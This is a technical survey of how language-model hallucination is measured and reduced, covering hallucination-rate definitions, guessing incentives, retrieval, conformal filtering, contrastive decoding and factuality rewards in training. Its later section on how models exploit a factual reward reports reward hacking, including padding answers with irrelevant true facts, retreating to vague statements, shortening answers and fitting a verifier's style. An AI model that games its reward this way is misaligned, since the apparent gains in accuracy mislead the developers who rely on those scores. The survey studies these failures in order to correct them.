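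The way refusals are counted can change the result considerably. FActScore leaves them out, but Wang and colleagues counted a refusal to write a long answer as fully correct. On the FActScore prompts, their training raised the share of answers counted as correct from 5% to 44%. Human evaluators found that the trained versions of the model refused about 30% of the questions, so refusals may account for most of the gain.

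### When the verifier is wrong

Let π be the true share of correct claims. If the verifier accepts a fraction a of the correct claims and a fraction b of the false ones, the measured precision is

aπ + b(1 − π)

Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of correct claims and 20% of false ones. A model with a true precision of 90% will score 87.5%, and one with a true precision of 50% will score 57.5%, so the real gap of 40 points shrinks to 30. If the verifier accepts a larger share of one model's false claims than of another's, perhaps because the first model writes more persuasively, it may even rank them in the wrong order.

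Kalai and colleagues note that language-model graders sometimes mark a bluffed answer as correct when it is wrong. Verifiers can also be too harsh. Wang and colleagues found that checking every claim in a model's written reasoning during training, as well as its final answer, improved results on some tests and worsened them on others. They suspect that the verifier treated tentative steps, which the model later corrected, as false claims. Their 2026 study averaged the verdicts of two judges on most tests, which reduces the effect of one judge's quirks but not of mistakes that both make.

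Splitting an answer into claims causes measurement errors of its own. If a biography mixes up two people with the same name, each claim may be true of one of them, even though the biography as a whole matches neither.

### Two hallucination rates

For short factual questions, evaluators usually sort answers into correct, wrong and declined. They then report a "hallucination rate", but the term has two common definitions:

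- wrong answers as a share of all questions
- wrong answers as a share of the questions the model did not answer correctly

Suppose model A answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, gets 8 wrong and declines 2. Model B answers 50 correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 30. Under the first definition, A's rate is 8% and B's is 20%, so A looks better. Under the second, A's rate is 80% (8/10) and B's is 40% (20/50), so B looks better.

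The first rate is the chance that the model will answer a question falsely, which depends partly on how much it knows. The second describes what the model does when it lacks the right answer. The chance that a given answer is wrong is a third rate, which is 8/98 for A and 20/70 for B.

Wang and colleagues used the first definition. Before they trained it, Qwen3-4B got 34% of the TriviaQA quiz questions right and 66% wrong. Its hallucination rate would have been 99% by the second definition, because it almost never declined to answer.

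### Current figures from AA-Omniscience

The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses the second definition. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the firm's test, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields including law, health and software engineering. In October 2026 the firm replaced it with version 1.1, removing questions that had become too easy or were already public. The firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes the current set as 3,000 private questions, which models answer without tools.

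Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives November rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. The table combines October figures from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) with newer results for Claude Fable 5.2 from the live results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Some entries are calculated from the published accuracy, hallucination rate and net score (the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong).

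| Model | Correct | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 4% |

The reversal occurs with the two Claude models. Fable gives fewer wrong answers than Opus but has a higher hallucination rate, because the rate divides wrong answers by all questions not answered correctly, and Fable has fewer such questions.

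The rate depends on reasoning effort as well as the model. The Claude and GPT figures are for maximum effort and the Gemini figures for high effort. At medium effort, Gemini 4 Carbon's rate falls from 11% to 4%, level with Argon's. A low rate does not show that a model knows much. The next lowest rate on the live page, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, and a model that declined every question would score 0%.

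Learning new facts can raise a model's hallucination rate. If Fable correctly answered some of the questions it now declines, amounting to 1% of all questions, its accuracy would rise to 80%, but its hallucination rate would rise from 57% (12/21) to 60% (12/20). Artificial Analysis gives accuracy a weight of 10% in its overall index and the non-hallucination rate a weight of 5%, so this improvement would slightly lower Fable's score.

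### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Many tests report only accuracy, giving one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of being right, guessing scores 0.1 points on average and abstaining scores zero. Kalai and colleagues compare this to an exam on which students bluff because a blank answer scores nothing. They argue that models still make things up after post-training partly because developers optimise them for such tests. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave at most partial credit.

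Their remedy is to subtract points for errors and tell the model how many. Let p be the model's chance of being right, and let a wrong answer cost λ points. The expected score from answering is

p − λ(1 − p)

Abstaining scores zero, so answering is worthwhile only when p > λ/(1 + λ). To place this boundary at a chosen confidence t, set λ/(1 + λ) = t and solve for λ:

λ = t/(1 − t)

A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of one point, 75% requires three and 90% requires nine. (The paper prints two points for 75%, but its formula gives three.) A threshold of zero gives ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

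The AA-Omniscience net score subtracts one point per error, which implies a threshold of 50%. Fable leads the four models in the table with 67. With a penalty of three, Fable, Carbon and Argon would be almost tied, at about 43, 44 and 42. With a penalty of nine, Argon would lead with about 29, followed by Carbon with 16, while Fable would fall to about −29 and Opus to −91. These models might have declined more often if they had known about the larger penalties. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the threshold because one model could then be best at every threshold.

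The right threshold t depends on how much harm an error does compared with the benefit of a correct answer. The threshold applies to each answer separately, so it is stricter than a target for overall accuracy, such as the percentage of correct statements that users can set in Gong and colleagues' method. If half of a model's answers have a 99% chance of being right and half have an 81% chance, the model will meet an overall target of 90%, but a threshold of 90% would rule out the answers with an 81% chance.

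### Objections to the guessing argument

The proof that guessing raises scores under right-or-wrong grading is sound, but it does not show how much of current models' guessing comes from benchmarks. Developers who compete on the same public tests have produced models with hallucination rates of 4% and 59%, so other training choices must matter a lot. The rate can also change quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra on the older questions.

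The threshold rule also works only if the model's confidence is close to its actual chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the model's confidence matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning but less closely afterwards. If a model is 95% confident in answers that are right 60% of the time, those answers will pass a 90% threshold even though 40% of them are wrong.

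Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting answers into correct, wrong and "I don't know" is crude. It treats a date that is off by a day the same as one that is off by a century, and it ignores hedging and other ways of expressing doubt. In practice, hedging is a poor substitute for abstention. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, so a grader that treated every hedge as "I don't know" would discard many correct answers and still keep most of the wrong ones.

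Some questions also lack the context needed for a single correct answer. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about mobile phones. When the models in *Wrong with Confidence* attempted questions with missing context, they were wrong 52% of the time, and only 6% of their answers began by stating an assumption or pointing out what was missing.

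## Improving factual accuracy without retraining

Developers who cannot change a model's weights can still reduce its factual errors, but their options depend on how much access they have to the model. Many commercial services return only text, so developers can work only with the prompt and the finished answer. Developers who run the model themselves can also use its next-token probabilities to change how it picks tokens, or read the numbers it computes internally.

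### Retrieval

In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and puts them in the prompt. This can supply facts the model never learned, such as recent events or private records.

The passage may not contain the answer, though. In *Two Views, Two Strengths*, Lee, Park and Lim (2026) gave six open models passages that lacked the answer and told them to reply "unknown" when it was missing. The models did so only 44% of the time.

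A misleading passage can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, asked when the Articles of Confederation took effect (March 1781) and supplied a passage about their ratification that gave the year 1780. On 100 questions with such distractors, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 50% without a passage to 29% with one. When the passage contained the right answer, accuracy rose from 48% to 83%. On these figures, retrieval raises average accuracy as long as fewer than about five in eight passages are distractors. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 also lost correct answers when given distractors.

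Finally, the model may ignore a good passage. In *Trusting Your Evidence*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) gave LLaMA a document listing Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, and it still answered that Argentina had won twice. The NQ-Swap test measures this by replacing the answer in a passage with another name and counting how often the model gives the replacement. In *CoCoA* (Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal, 2025), Llama-3-70B gave the replacement 56% of the time.

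The easiest remedy is to give the model a stricter instruction. When Lee, Park and Lim told models to follow the passage even if it contradicted what they had learned, scores on NQ-Swap rose by 3.4 points. But NQ-Swap measures whether a model's answers follow the passage, and its passages are false. A method that raises the score will also make a model repeat errors in the documents it retrieves, so someone has to check the documents first.

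### Removing doubtful claims

A second method that needs only text works by editing the finished answer. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) split GPT-4's answers into claims, gave each a confidence score and deleted those below a cutoff. They set the cutoff with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that guarantees how often the remaining text will be free of errors.

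To set the cutoff, people first check the answers to n sample prompts. Suppose one answer makes four claims with confidence scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, and only the third is false. Any cutoff above 0.6 makes this answer safe, although it also deletes the true claim that scored 0.4. Each of the n answers has a lowest safe cutoff of this kind. If α is the acceptable share of answers with errors, the method sorts these cutoffs from lowest to highest and uses the one in position

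k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 checked answers and α = 0.2, k is 80. A new prompt from the same source is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among the other 99, so there is an 80% chance that its own lowest safe cutoff is no higher than the chosen one. In general,

P(no false claim remains) ≥ 1 − α

This holds even if the confidence scores are poor, but poor scores cause the method to delete more true claims.

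On FActScore biographies, the method raised the share of GPT-4's answers with no false claims from 30% to 80%. On mathematics problems, the share rose from 75% to 95%. This measure counts an empty answer as correct, but the method kept most claims. Because filtering only removes text, it can't correct a wrong date or add a missing one.

The guarantee is an average over prompts. If nine prompts in ten are about famous people, a 90% guarantee can hold even when every answer about an obscure person contains an error. The guarantee also requires the new prompts and answers to be exchangeable with the checked ones, meaning their order makes no statistical difference. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024) applies this condition to the prompts, responses, claims and truth labels together, so a developer who switches models has to check a new sample.

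Deleting claims one at a time can also break an argument, because a later step may depend on a deleted one. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as true. The method relies on a graph of the dependencies between claims, but *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) points out that the true dependencies may not be available in practice.

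### Reducing randomness within a sentence

A developer with access to token probabilities can limit the random choices that turn a correct statement into a false one. *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (Lee, Ping and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early method, factual-nucleus sampling, which modifies nucleus sampling. Nucleus sampling draws each token from the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold p.

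The researchers suspected that randomness does more harm late in a sentence. Many words can follow "Samuel Witwer's father", but once the sentence reaches "Samuel Witwer's father is a", few continuations are true. They therefore lowered the threshold as the sentence went on:

pₜ = max(ω, p · λᵗ⁻¹)

Here t is the token's position in the sentence, λ sets how fast the threshold decays, and ω is the minimum threshold. With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, the thresholds for the first four tokens are 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and 0.656. The threshold reaches its minimum at the twelfth token and returns to 0.9 when a new sentence starts.

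Suppose the four most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05. At the start of a sentence, the model could pick any of the top three. At the third token it could pick either of the top two, and from the twelfth onward it would always pick the most likely one, as in greedy decoding.

Lee, Ping and colleagues tested the method on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. They counted a named entity, such as a person or place, as an error if it did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article.

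| Decoding | Entity errors | Diversity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.9 | 52.4% | 0.88 | 0.2% |
| Greedy | 39.9% | 0.05 | 33.1% |
| Factual-nucleus sampling | 42.1% | 0.55 | 7.1% |

The method kept most of greedy decoding's accuracy with much less repetition. Without the reset or the floor, repetition was 30.7%, and adding the reset alone cut it to 10.3%.

Even greedy decoding left many errors. In a much larger model, these included swapping one name for a similar one. For example, the model credited the novel behind the film *The Best of Me* to Gayle Forman instead of Nicholas Sparks.

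### Amplifying the supplied text

Unlike a lower sampling threshold, contrastive decoding can change which token ranks first. The version that Shi and colleagues proposed, context-aware decoding (CAD), runs the model twice at each step, once with the supplied document c and once without it. It then favours tokens that the document made more likely:

score(y) = p(y|c, x) · [p(y|c, x) / p(y|x)]^α

Rescaling the scores to sum to 1 gives the new probabilities. By Bayes' rule, the ratio in brackets is proportional to p(c|x, y), so CAD is another form of the reweighting used in controlled generation. The strength of the reweighting is set by α, and α = 0 gives ordinary decoding.

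In the World Cup example, suppose the document lowers the model's probability for "Two" from 0.9 to 0.6 and raises its probability for "Three" from 0.1 to 0.4. At α = 1, the scores are 0.6²/0.9 = 0.4 for "Two" and 0.4²/0.1 = 1.6 for "Three". Rescaling the scores to sum to 1 gives "Three" a probability of 0.8. On NQ-Swap, CAD raised the percentage of LLaMA-30B's answers that matched the expected wording (exact match) from 9.6 to 37.7.

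The same calculation can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.8 both with and without the passage, while the passage raises the probability of a stray word it contains from 0.01 to 0.1. At α = 1, the right answer scores 0.8 and the stray word scores 1.0. Lee, Park and Lim found errors that fit this pattern. In one, the passage said that Rashida Jones played Zooey Rice. When asked who played the part, the model gave Jones's name with ordinary sampling but answered "Zooey Rice" with CAD.

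Several later methods adjust the strength to the situation. AdaCAD sets α at each token based on how much the two distributions differ. CoCoA also accounts for how confident the model is with and without the document. Khandelwal and colleagues compared them on Llama-3-70B, using passages that either contradicted or agreed with what the model had learned.

| Decoding | Accuracy, contradicting passages | Accuracy, agreeing passages |
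|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 51.6% | 88.2% |
| CAD | 79.6% | 64.0% |
| AdaCAD | 62.8% | 86.4% |
| CoCoA | 80.8% | 86.6% |

CoCoA's result is hard to explain from its published formula, which takes a weighted average of the two sets of log probabilities. If the remembered answer ranks above the passage's answer in both sets, it also ranks higher in any weighted average of them, so the formula should rarely beat greedy decoding when the passage contradicts the remembered answer. The formula also gives the document less weight as the conflict grows, although the paper's text describes the opposite.

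Tao and Agrawal's tests give another reason for caution, because they imply that CoCoA did worse than AdaCAD on their controlled questions, the reverse of the ranking in CoCoA's own paper. Their method, NWCAD, usually chooses one of the two distributions instead of combining them. If the distributions are similar and the model is confident without the document, NWCAD ignores the document. Otherwise, it uses the distribution with the document if one token is clearly the most likely, and falls back on another method, such as CAD or CoCoA, if not. On the controlled questions, switching to NWCAD gained 22 to 32 points over CoCoA alone, but only 7 to 14 over AdaCAD alone. The fallback handled only 1% to 2% of tokens, so it hardly affected NWCAD's scores, and CoCoA must have had the lower score to begin with.

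NWCAD's large gains came partly from the choice of questions. To test whether a method preserves correct answers, Tao and Agrawal used questions the model already answered correctly and with high confidence, the ones NWCAD is most likely to protect. They also tuned its thresholds on these sets. On the less selective set of 100 questions with distractors, NWCAD reached 31%, only two points better than ordinary decoding with the passage and far below the 50% achieved without a passage. A misleading passage can change the model's predictions as much as a helpful one, so comparing distributions cannot show which passage is true.

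The most recent of these tests, by Lee, Park and Lim, used Qwen3, Llama-3.1 and Mistral models with up to 14 billion parameters. CAD gained 7.8 points on contradicting passages and lost 2.1 on ordinary ones. Their alternative, factorized contrastive decoding, compares the full prompt with two altered versions. One tells the model to ignore the passage, and the other swaps in an unrelated passage. With ℓ for the log probability under the full prompt, and ℓ_D and ℓ_E for those under the changed directive and the changed evidence, a token's score is

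s = ℓ + 1.0 · (ℓ − ℓ_D) + 0.5 · (ℓ − ℓ_E)

The changed directive mainly affects passages that contradict what the model learned, so the method gives it more weight with little harm elsewhere. The method gained 7.2 points on contradicting passages and 0.8 on ordinary ones. When a passage contained no answer, it also raised the share of "unknown" replies from 44% to 50%, but it took about three times as long as ordinary sampling.

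### Amplifying ignored words

CoDA, the decoding method from Zhang and colleagues' work on knowledge overshadowing, applies the same idea to the question itself. It looks for a word that the model is ignoring, such as "African" in a request for a famous African machine learning researcher, and amplifies that word's effect:

1. Mask one token of the prompt at a time.
2. Compare the next-token probabilities for the full and masked prompts, ignoring tokens with less than 1% of the top token's probability.
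3. Add up the log ratios of the tokens that the full prompt makes less likely. Then add a reward for each token that passes the 1% cutoff only with the full prompt. A positive total marks the masked word as overshadowed.
4. Subtract the masked prompt's log probabilities from the full prompt's and choose the token with the highest result.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, the names Bengio, LeCun and Cissé (Moustapha Cissé is a Senegalese researcher). The probabilities here are invented.

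| Token | Full prompt | "African" masked | Score after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | 0.60 | 0.950 | log(0.60/0.950) = −0.46 |
| LeCun | 0.04 | 0.045 | log(0.04/0.045) = −0.12 |
| Cissé | 0.36 | 0.005 | log(0.36/0.045) = 2.08 |

Without "African", Cissé's probability falls below the cutoff of 0.0095. CoDA therefore subtracts LeCun's masked log probability, log 0.045, which is the lowest among the tokens that the full prompt made less likely. The reward for Cissé is also 2.08, so the total in step 3 is 2.08 − 0.46 − 0.12 = 1.50. Because this is positive, CoDA marks "African" as overshadowed and picks Cissé, although greedy decoding would have picked Bengio.

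CoDA would have discarded the name Cissé if its probability under the full prompt had been below 0.006. The method can therefore recover a suppressed association, but not one that the model has barely learned.

Zhang and colleagues tested CoDA on Llama-2-7b-chat and Mistral-7b. They compared it with self-consistency, which picks the most consistent of several sampled answers, and DoLa, which contrasts predictions from different layers of the network. The table gives exact-match scores on NQ-Swap and on their own overshadowing test built from random tokens.

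| Decoding | NQ-Swap, Llama | NQ-Swap, Mistral | Synthetic, Llama | Synthetic, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 8.5 | 12.6 | 20.8 | 21.6 |
| Self-consistency | 9.4 | 11.4 | 16.4 | 20.8 |
| DoLa | 13.8 | 15.9 | 31.8 | 34.6 |
| CoDA | 26.8 | 27.7 | 46.8 | 49.5 |

Self-consistency lowered three of the four scores. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it reinforces popular associations, since an error that appears in most samples will look consistent. Asking the model to reason step by step worked better than DoLa on NQ-Swap, with scores of 19.2 and 19.5.

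The study left out CAD, the obvious method to compare on NQ-Swap. In *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) found that CAD raised Llama-2-7B's score on that test from 36.5 to 47.5. This 11-point gain is smaller than CoDA's 18.3, but the two studies are not directly comparable because they scored answers differently. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge, while the CoDA study used exact match, which can mark a correct answer wrong because of its wording. That may partly explain why greedy decoding scored only 8.5 in the CoDA study.

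CoDA's detection step is weak. It predicted errors with 18% to 53% accuracy, although asking the model whether it was confident did far worse, at 0% to 5%. With Llama-2-7B, CoDA lowered scores by 1.5 points on MMLU, a broad exam, and 1.8 on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, but raised them slightly on three other general tests.

Both models date from 2023 and are small by current standards. The tests on Qwen3 and Llama-3.1 show that contrasting prompts still works on newer open models, but they did not include CoDA or its search for ignored words. One of these tests, MemoTrap, supplies no passage and asks for a well-known quote with a changed last word. Contrasting the prompt with one that requested a different ending raised average accuracy from 66% to 72%. Contrast can therefore help these models follow a detail of a request that conflicts with a memorised phrase. However, the researchers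 specified which detail to alter, whereas CoDA has to find it.

### Reading the network's internal states

DoLa, which Chuang and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs only one prompt. A language model computes its prediction in a series of layers. DoLa compares the final prediction with a provisional one from an earlier layer and favours tokens whose probability rises between the two. If one name goes from 0.1 to 0.3 and a more common one stays at 0.5, their ratios are 3 and 1, so DoLa raises the first name's probability relative to the second's. This relies on later layers containing more of the relevant knowledge. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, DoLa gained 11 to 13 points on the synthetic questions but only 3 to 5 on NQ-Swap.

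Zhou and colleagues used internal states to decide when to apply contrastive decoding. Their method, DCRD, uses the model's attention weights, which set how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. It calculates how each attention head divides its weight between the supplied text and the words already generated. A small classifier uses these figures to predict whether the supplied text conflicts with what the model has learned. If it predicts a conflict, DCRD applies a form of CAD whose strength also depends on the attention weights. Otherwise, DCRD uses greedy decoding.

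Across six question-answering tests, Llama-3-8B averaged 67.7% with greedy decoding, 60.2% with CAD, 71.0% with AdaCAD and 77.1% with DCRD. On one test, replacing the classifier's predictions with random ones lowered accuracy from 81.1% to 71.5%.

The language model needs no retraining, but the classifier needs labelled examples. When Zhou and colleagues trained the classifier on one dataset and tested it on another, accuracy fell by 1.3 to 4.3 points. DCRD took 0.96 seconds per question, compared with 0.50 for CAD.

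### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends first on what causes the errors. A developer can find out by repeating questions the model got wrong, this time with a reliable passage in the prompt. If the answers become correct, the model was missing the facts or failing to recall them, and retrieval is the best option. If the model still gives its old answers, the problem is how it uses the passage.

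| What goes wrong | What to try first | If token probabilities are available |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the fact | Retrieval | Nothing further, since decoding cannot supply it |
| The model ignores a reliable passage | A stricter instruction | Factorized contrastive decoding |
| The model ignores a word in the question | Rewording, or step-by-step reasoning | CoDA, after testing it on the model in use |
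| The answer is right on some attempts and wrong on others | A lower temperature | Greedy decoding for short answers, factual-nucleus sampling for long ones |
| Long answers mix true and false claims | Conformal filtering | The same |

Contrastive decoding makes sense only when the documents are more reliable than the model's memory, as with a company's current price list. For passages from an open web search, the first step should be to check the sources and leave out weak matches, because none of the decoding methods can detect whether a passage corrects the model's memory or introduces an error.

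Any method that strengthens the influence of the passage needs separate tests on questions where the passage should change the answer and on questions the model already answers correctly, because an average over both can hide a loss on one of them. In Khandelwal and colleagues' comparison, CAD averaged 71.8% over the two kinds of passage, slightly better than greedy decoding's 69.9%, even though it lost 24 points on the passages that agreed with the model.

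## Training a model to state fewer falsehoods

Developers who can change a model's weights can train it to be more accurate by default, without adding documents to each prompt or changing the decoding method. The training signal must favour true statements over false ones. The signal can be factual answers for the model to imitate, pairs of answers with the more factual one labelled, or a reward for factual answers in reinforcement learning.

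### Choosing the signal

Fine-tuning a model to imitate correct answers can make it less truthful. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the correct answers to a set of factual questions, then tested it on four question sets without retrieval. Wrong answers rose from 53% to 75% of all questions, and correct ones fell from 32% to 25%. The original model had declined to answer about 15% of the questions, but the fine-tuned one declined none. The likely cause is that the training answers included facts the model had never learned, which trained it to answer even when it lacked the relevant facts.

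A developer can avoid training a model on unfamiliar facts by using the model's own best answers. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, had Qwen3-8B write eight answers to each prompt and measured their precision. For imitation training, they used the most precise answer. For preference optimisation, they paired the two answers that differed most in precision, as long as their lengths differed by less than 10%, so that the model could not simply learn to write less.

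Neither imitation nor preference optimisation helped much. Across two tests of long answers, the error rate (the share of claims without support) was 61.9% before training, 60.9% after imitation and 53.4% after preference optimisation. Chen and colleagues blame the fixed training data, which came from the original model. Even the best of eight answers usually contains errors, and the model learns those too. Reinforcement learning scores new answers as the model changes, but the reward has to depend on factual accuracy. When a judge rewarded general quality, the error rate rose to 65.4%.

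### A reward for answers without contradictions

Chen and colleagues propose a binary retrieval-augmented reward. They took prompts from real conversations with chatbots and stored up to ten relevant web pages for each one. During training, a program finds the eight stored passages closest to the model's answer, and a verifier, Qwen3-32B, compares them with the whole answer. The reward is 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise.

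A claim that the passages do not mention also passes the check, although it counted as an error in the tests. Checking the whole answer at once made training two to four times as fast as checking each claim separately.

An algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) turns the rewards into changes to the weights. The model writes eight answers to the same prompt, and each answer receives an advantage:

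A = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose two of the eight answers pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each passing answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about 1.73, and each failing one has −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. Training makes every token in the two passing answers more likely and every token in the other six less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the rewards are equal and the group provides no training signal for accuracy.

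Long answers rarely earn a reward that requires every claim to be true. If an answer makes 20 independent claims and each has a 95% chance of being true, there is a 36% chance that all are true (0.95²⁰). If each claim has an 80% chance, the answer passes about 1% of the time, and roughly nine in ten groups of answers contain none that pass.

This pushes the model to say less, especially where it is unsure. Suppose 15 of the 20 claims have a 99% chance of being true and the other five have an 80% chance. The full answer passes 28% of the time. Leaving out the five doubtful claims raises that to 86%, but leaving out five of the others raises it only to 30%.

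The results for Qwen3-8B fit this account. The last column is the score on AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares answers to everyday requests.

| Training | Errors in long answers | Wrong answers to short questions | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Imitation | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 |
| Preference optimisation | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
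| Binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

Training reduced the average number of claims per biography from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. It therefore removed about 16 false claims per biography and left about five, so more than a third of the remaining claims were false.

In long answers, the binary reward's lead over the VeriScore reward comes almost entirely from biographies, where the error rates were 45.8% and 51.7%. On the other long-form test, which covers a wider range of subjects, they were 29.2% and 29.5%. The two rewards differ more in their effect on general quality. Chen and colleagues stopped training whenever a version of the model lost more than 10% on any of their ten general benchmarks, which partly explains the good scores on those benchmarks. But the VeriScore run lost 23% of its AlpacaEval score even though they ended it after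 half as many steps.

### How models exploit a factual reward

VeriScore gives partial credit, so the model can raise its score without becoming more useful. Chen and colleagues found that the model added true but irrelevant facts and replaced details with general statements that are hard to get wrong. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes a medical model, warns that any reward based on an error rate has the same problem. An answer with two false claims out of ten has an error rate of 20%, and adding ten trivial true claims lowers it to 10% without correcting anything. To address this, the paper makes the strength of the factual penalty depend on how well the answer does at the medical task.

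Under the binary reward, a single contradiction fails an answer, no matter how many true statements the model adds. But the all-or-nothing score only partly explains why the method works. Quality still suffered when Chen and colleagues turned VeriScore into a pass-or-fail reward with a cutoff of 0.5. It also suffered when their own verifier rated each answer from 0 to 10, because the model learned which writing styles the verifier preferred.

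The binary reward has a weakness in that very short answers pass easily. The KL penalty, which keeps the new model close to the original, helps prevent this if it is strong enough. In one comparison, a model trained with a penalty coefficient of 0.001 wrote brief, uninformative answers and its AlpacaEval score fell. Its answers stayed informative when the coefficient was 0.003. The paper does not name that model, and its main experiment used 0.001 for Qwen3-8B without the score falling. The safe value therefore seems to depend on the model, and a developer has to find it by testing.

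Theory is little help in choosing β. The ideal solution multiplies the odds of a passing answer over a failing one by exp(1/β), which is very large at either setting. A perfectly trained model would almost never fail in either case, so the difference probably comes from the path training takes and where it stops.

Wang and colleagues (2025) removed the KL penalty and rewarded an answer only if every claim had support. They added a small penalty for answers with little detail, but Qwen3-4B still wrote less. On LongFact, its precision rose from 90% to 97% while the average number of claims fell from 22.6 to 14.7. On questions about a supplied document, the number of claims fell from 8.5 to 4.2. They then rewarded the model for making as many claims as it had before training. Its answers became longer, but this version was the least accurate of those they compared.

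They also found a smaller difference between the two kinds of reward than Chen and colleagues did. A reward equal to the share of supported claims gave slightly better precision than the all-or-nothing reward, but no clear advantage in the share of error-free answers.

A later comparison raises more doubt about how widely the binary reward works. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trained several models with both rewards and measured the VeriScore F-score, which combines precision with the number of supported claims.

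| Model | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

Qwen3-8B gained almost nothing in the comparison by Luo and colleagues, where its biography score went from 39.9 to 40.1, and the different measure does not explain this. In the original study, its biographies kept the same number of correct claims and lost most of the false ones, which should raise the F-score clearly. Different training prompts or settings are a more likely explanation. Until someone identifies the cause, the 37.5% error rate is best treated as the result of one well-tuned run.

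### Paying for coverage

A reward that only punishes errors will always favour short answers, so another approach is to pay for content directly. The checklists that Wang and colleagues wrote for their 2026 study can serve as a reward as well as a measure. Because rewarding either support or coverage alone had lowered the other, they combined the two:

reward = 0.5 · G + 0.4 · C + 0.1 · W

G is 1 if every sentence has support and 0 otherwise, C is the coverage score, and W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer over one from the original model.

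Suppose a long answer covers every point on the checklist, wins the judge's comparison and has a 30% chance of being fully supported. A short answer covers a quarter of the points, loses the comparison and has a 90% chance of being fully supported. If only support counts, the expected reward is 0.3 for the long answer and 0.9 for the short one, so training favours the short answer. Under the combined reward, the expected values are 0.65 and 0.53, so training favours the long answer.

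The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

| Model and reward | Fully supported answers | Coverage | Claims | Creative writing wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 21% | 0.46 | 16.0 | 21% |
| Qwen, support only | 41% | 0.33 | 11.7 | 11% |
| Qwen, combined | 27% | 0.50 | 24.9 | 29% |
| Llama, before training | 21% | 0.36 | 19.4 | 5% |
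| Llama, support only | 51% | 0.16 | 8.6 | 2% |
| Llama, combined | 38% | 0.46 | 17.8 | 6% |

The combined reward improved every quality measure for both models, but it lost much of the gain in support. On Qwen, it kept only about six of the 20 points that the support-only reward had added. Factual tests would miss that training for support alone roughly halved Qwen's win rate on stories and other creative writing requests, where there was little to verify.

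These averages also obscure a decline on one test. When Qwen3-4B had to write biographies from memory, the share of fully supported answers fell from about 10% before training to below 1% after it, whichever reward was used. Wang and colleagues attribute the low scores on this test to gaps in the models' knowledge, which training on these prompts could not fill, but such gaps do not explain why the score fell.

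In early runs with the Llama model, the support-only reward also made answers much shorter within a few steps, so the researchers had to give very short answers a fixed penalty without checking them.

### Finding the faulty step

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so if one sentence in a long answer is false, training also makes the true sentences around it less likely. *FARCA* (2026) argues that the training algorithm can't distinguish true passages from false ones when the whole text gets a single factual score. Its method assigns credit to smaller parts of an answer. On four hallucination benchmarks, it beat the best competing method by an average of 1.75 points with a small Qwen model and 2.21 points with a small Llama model.

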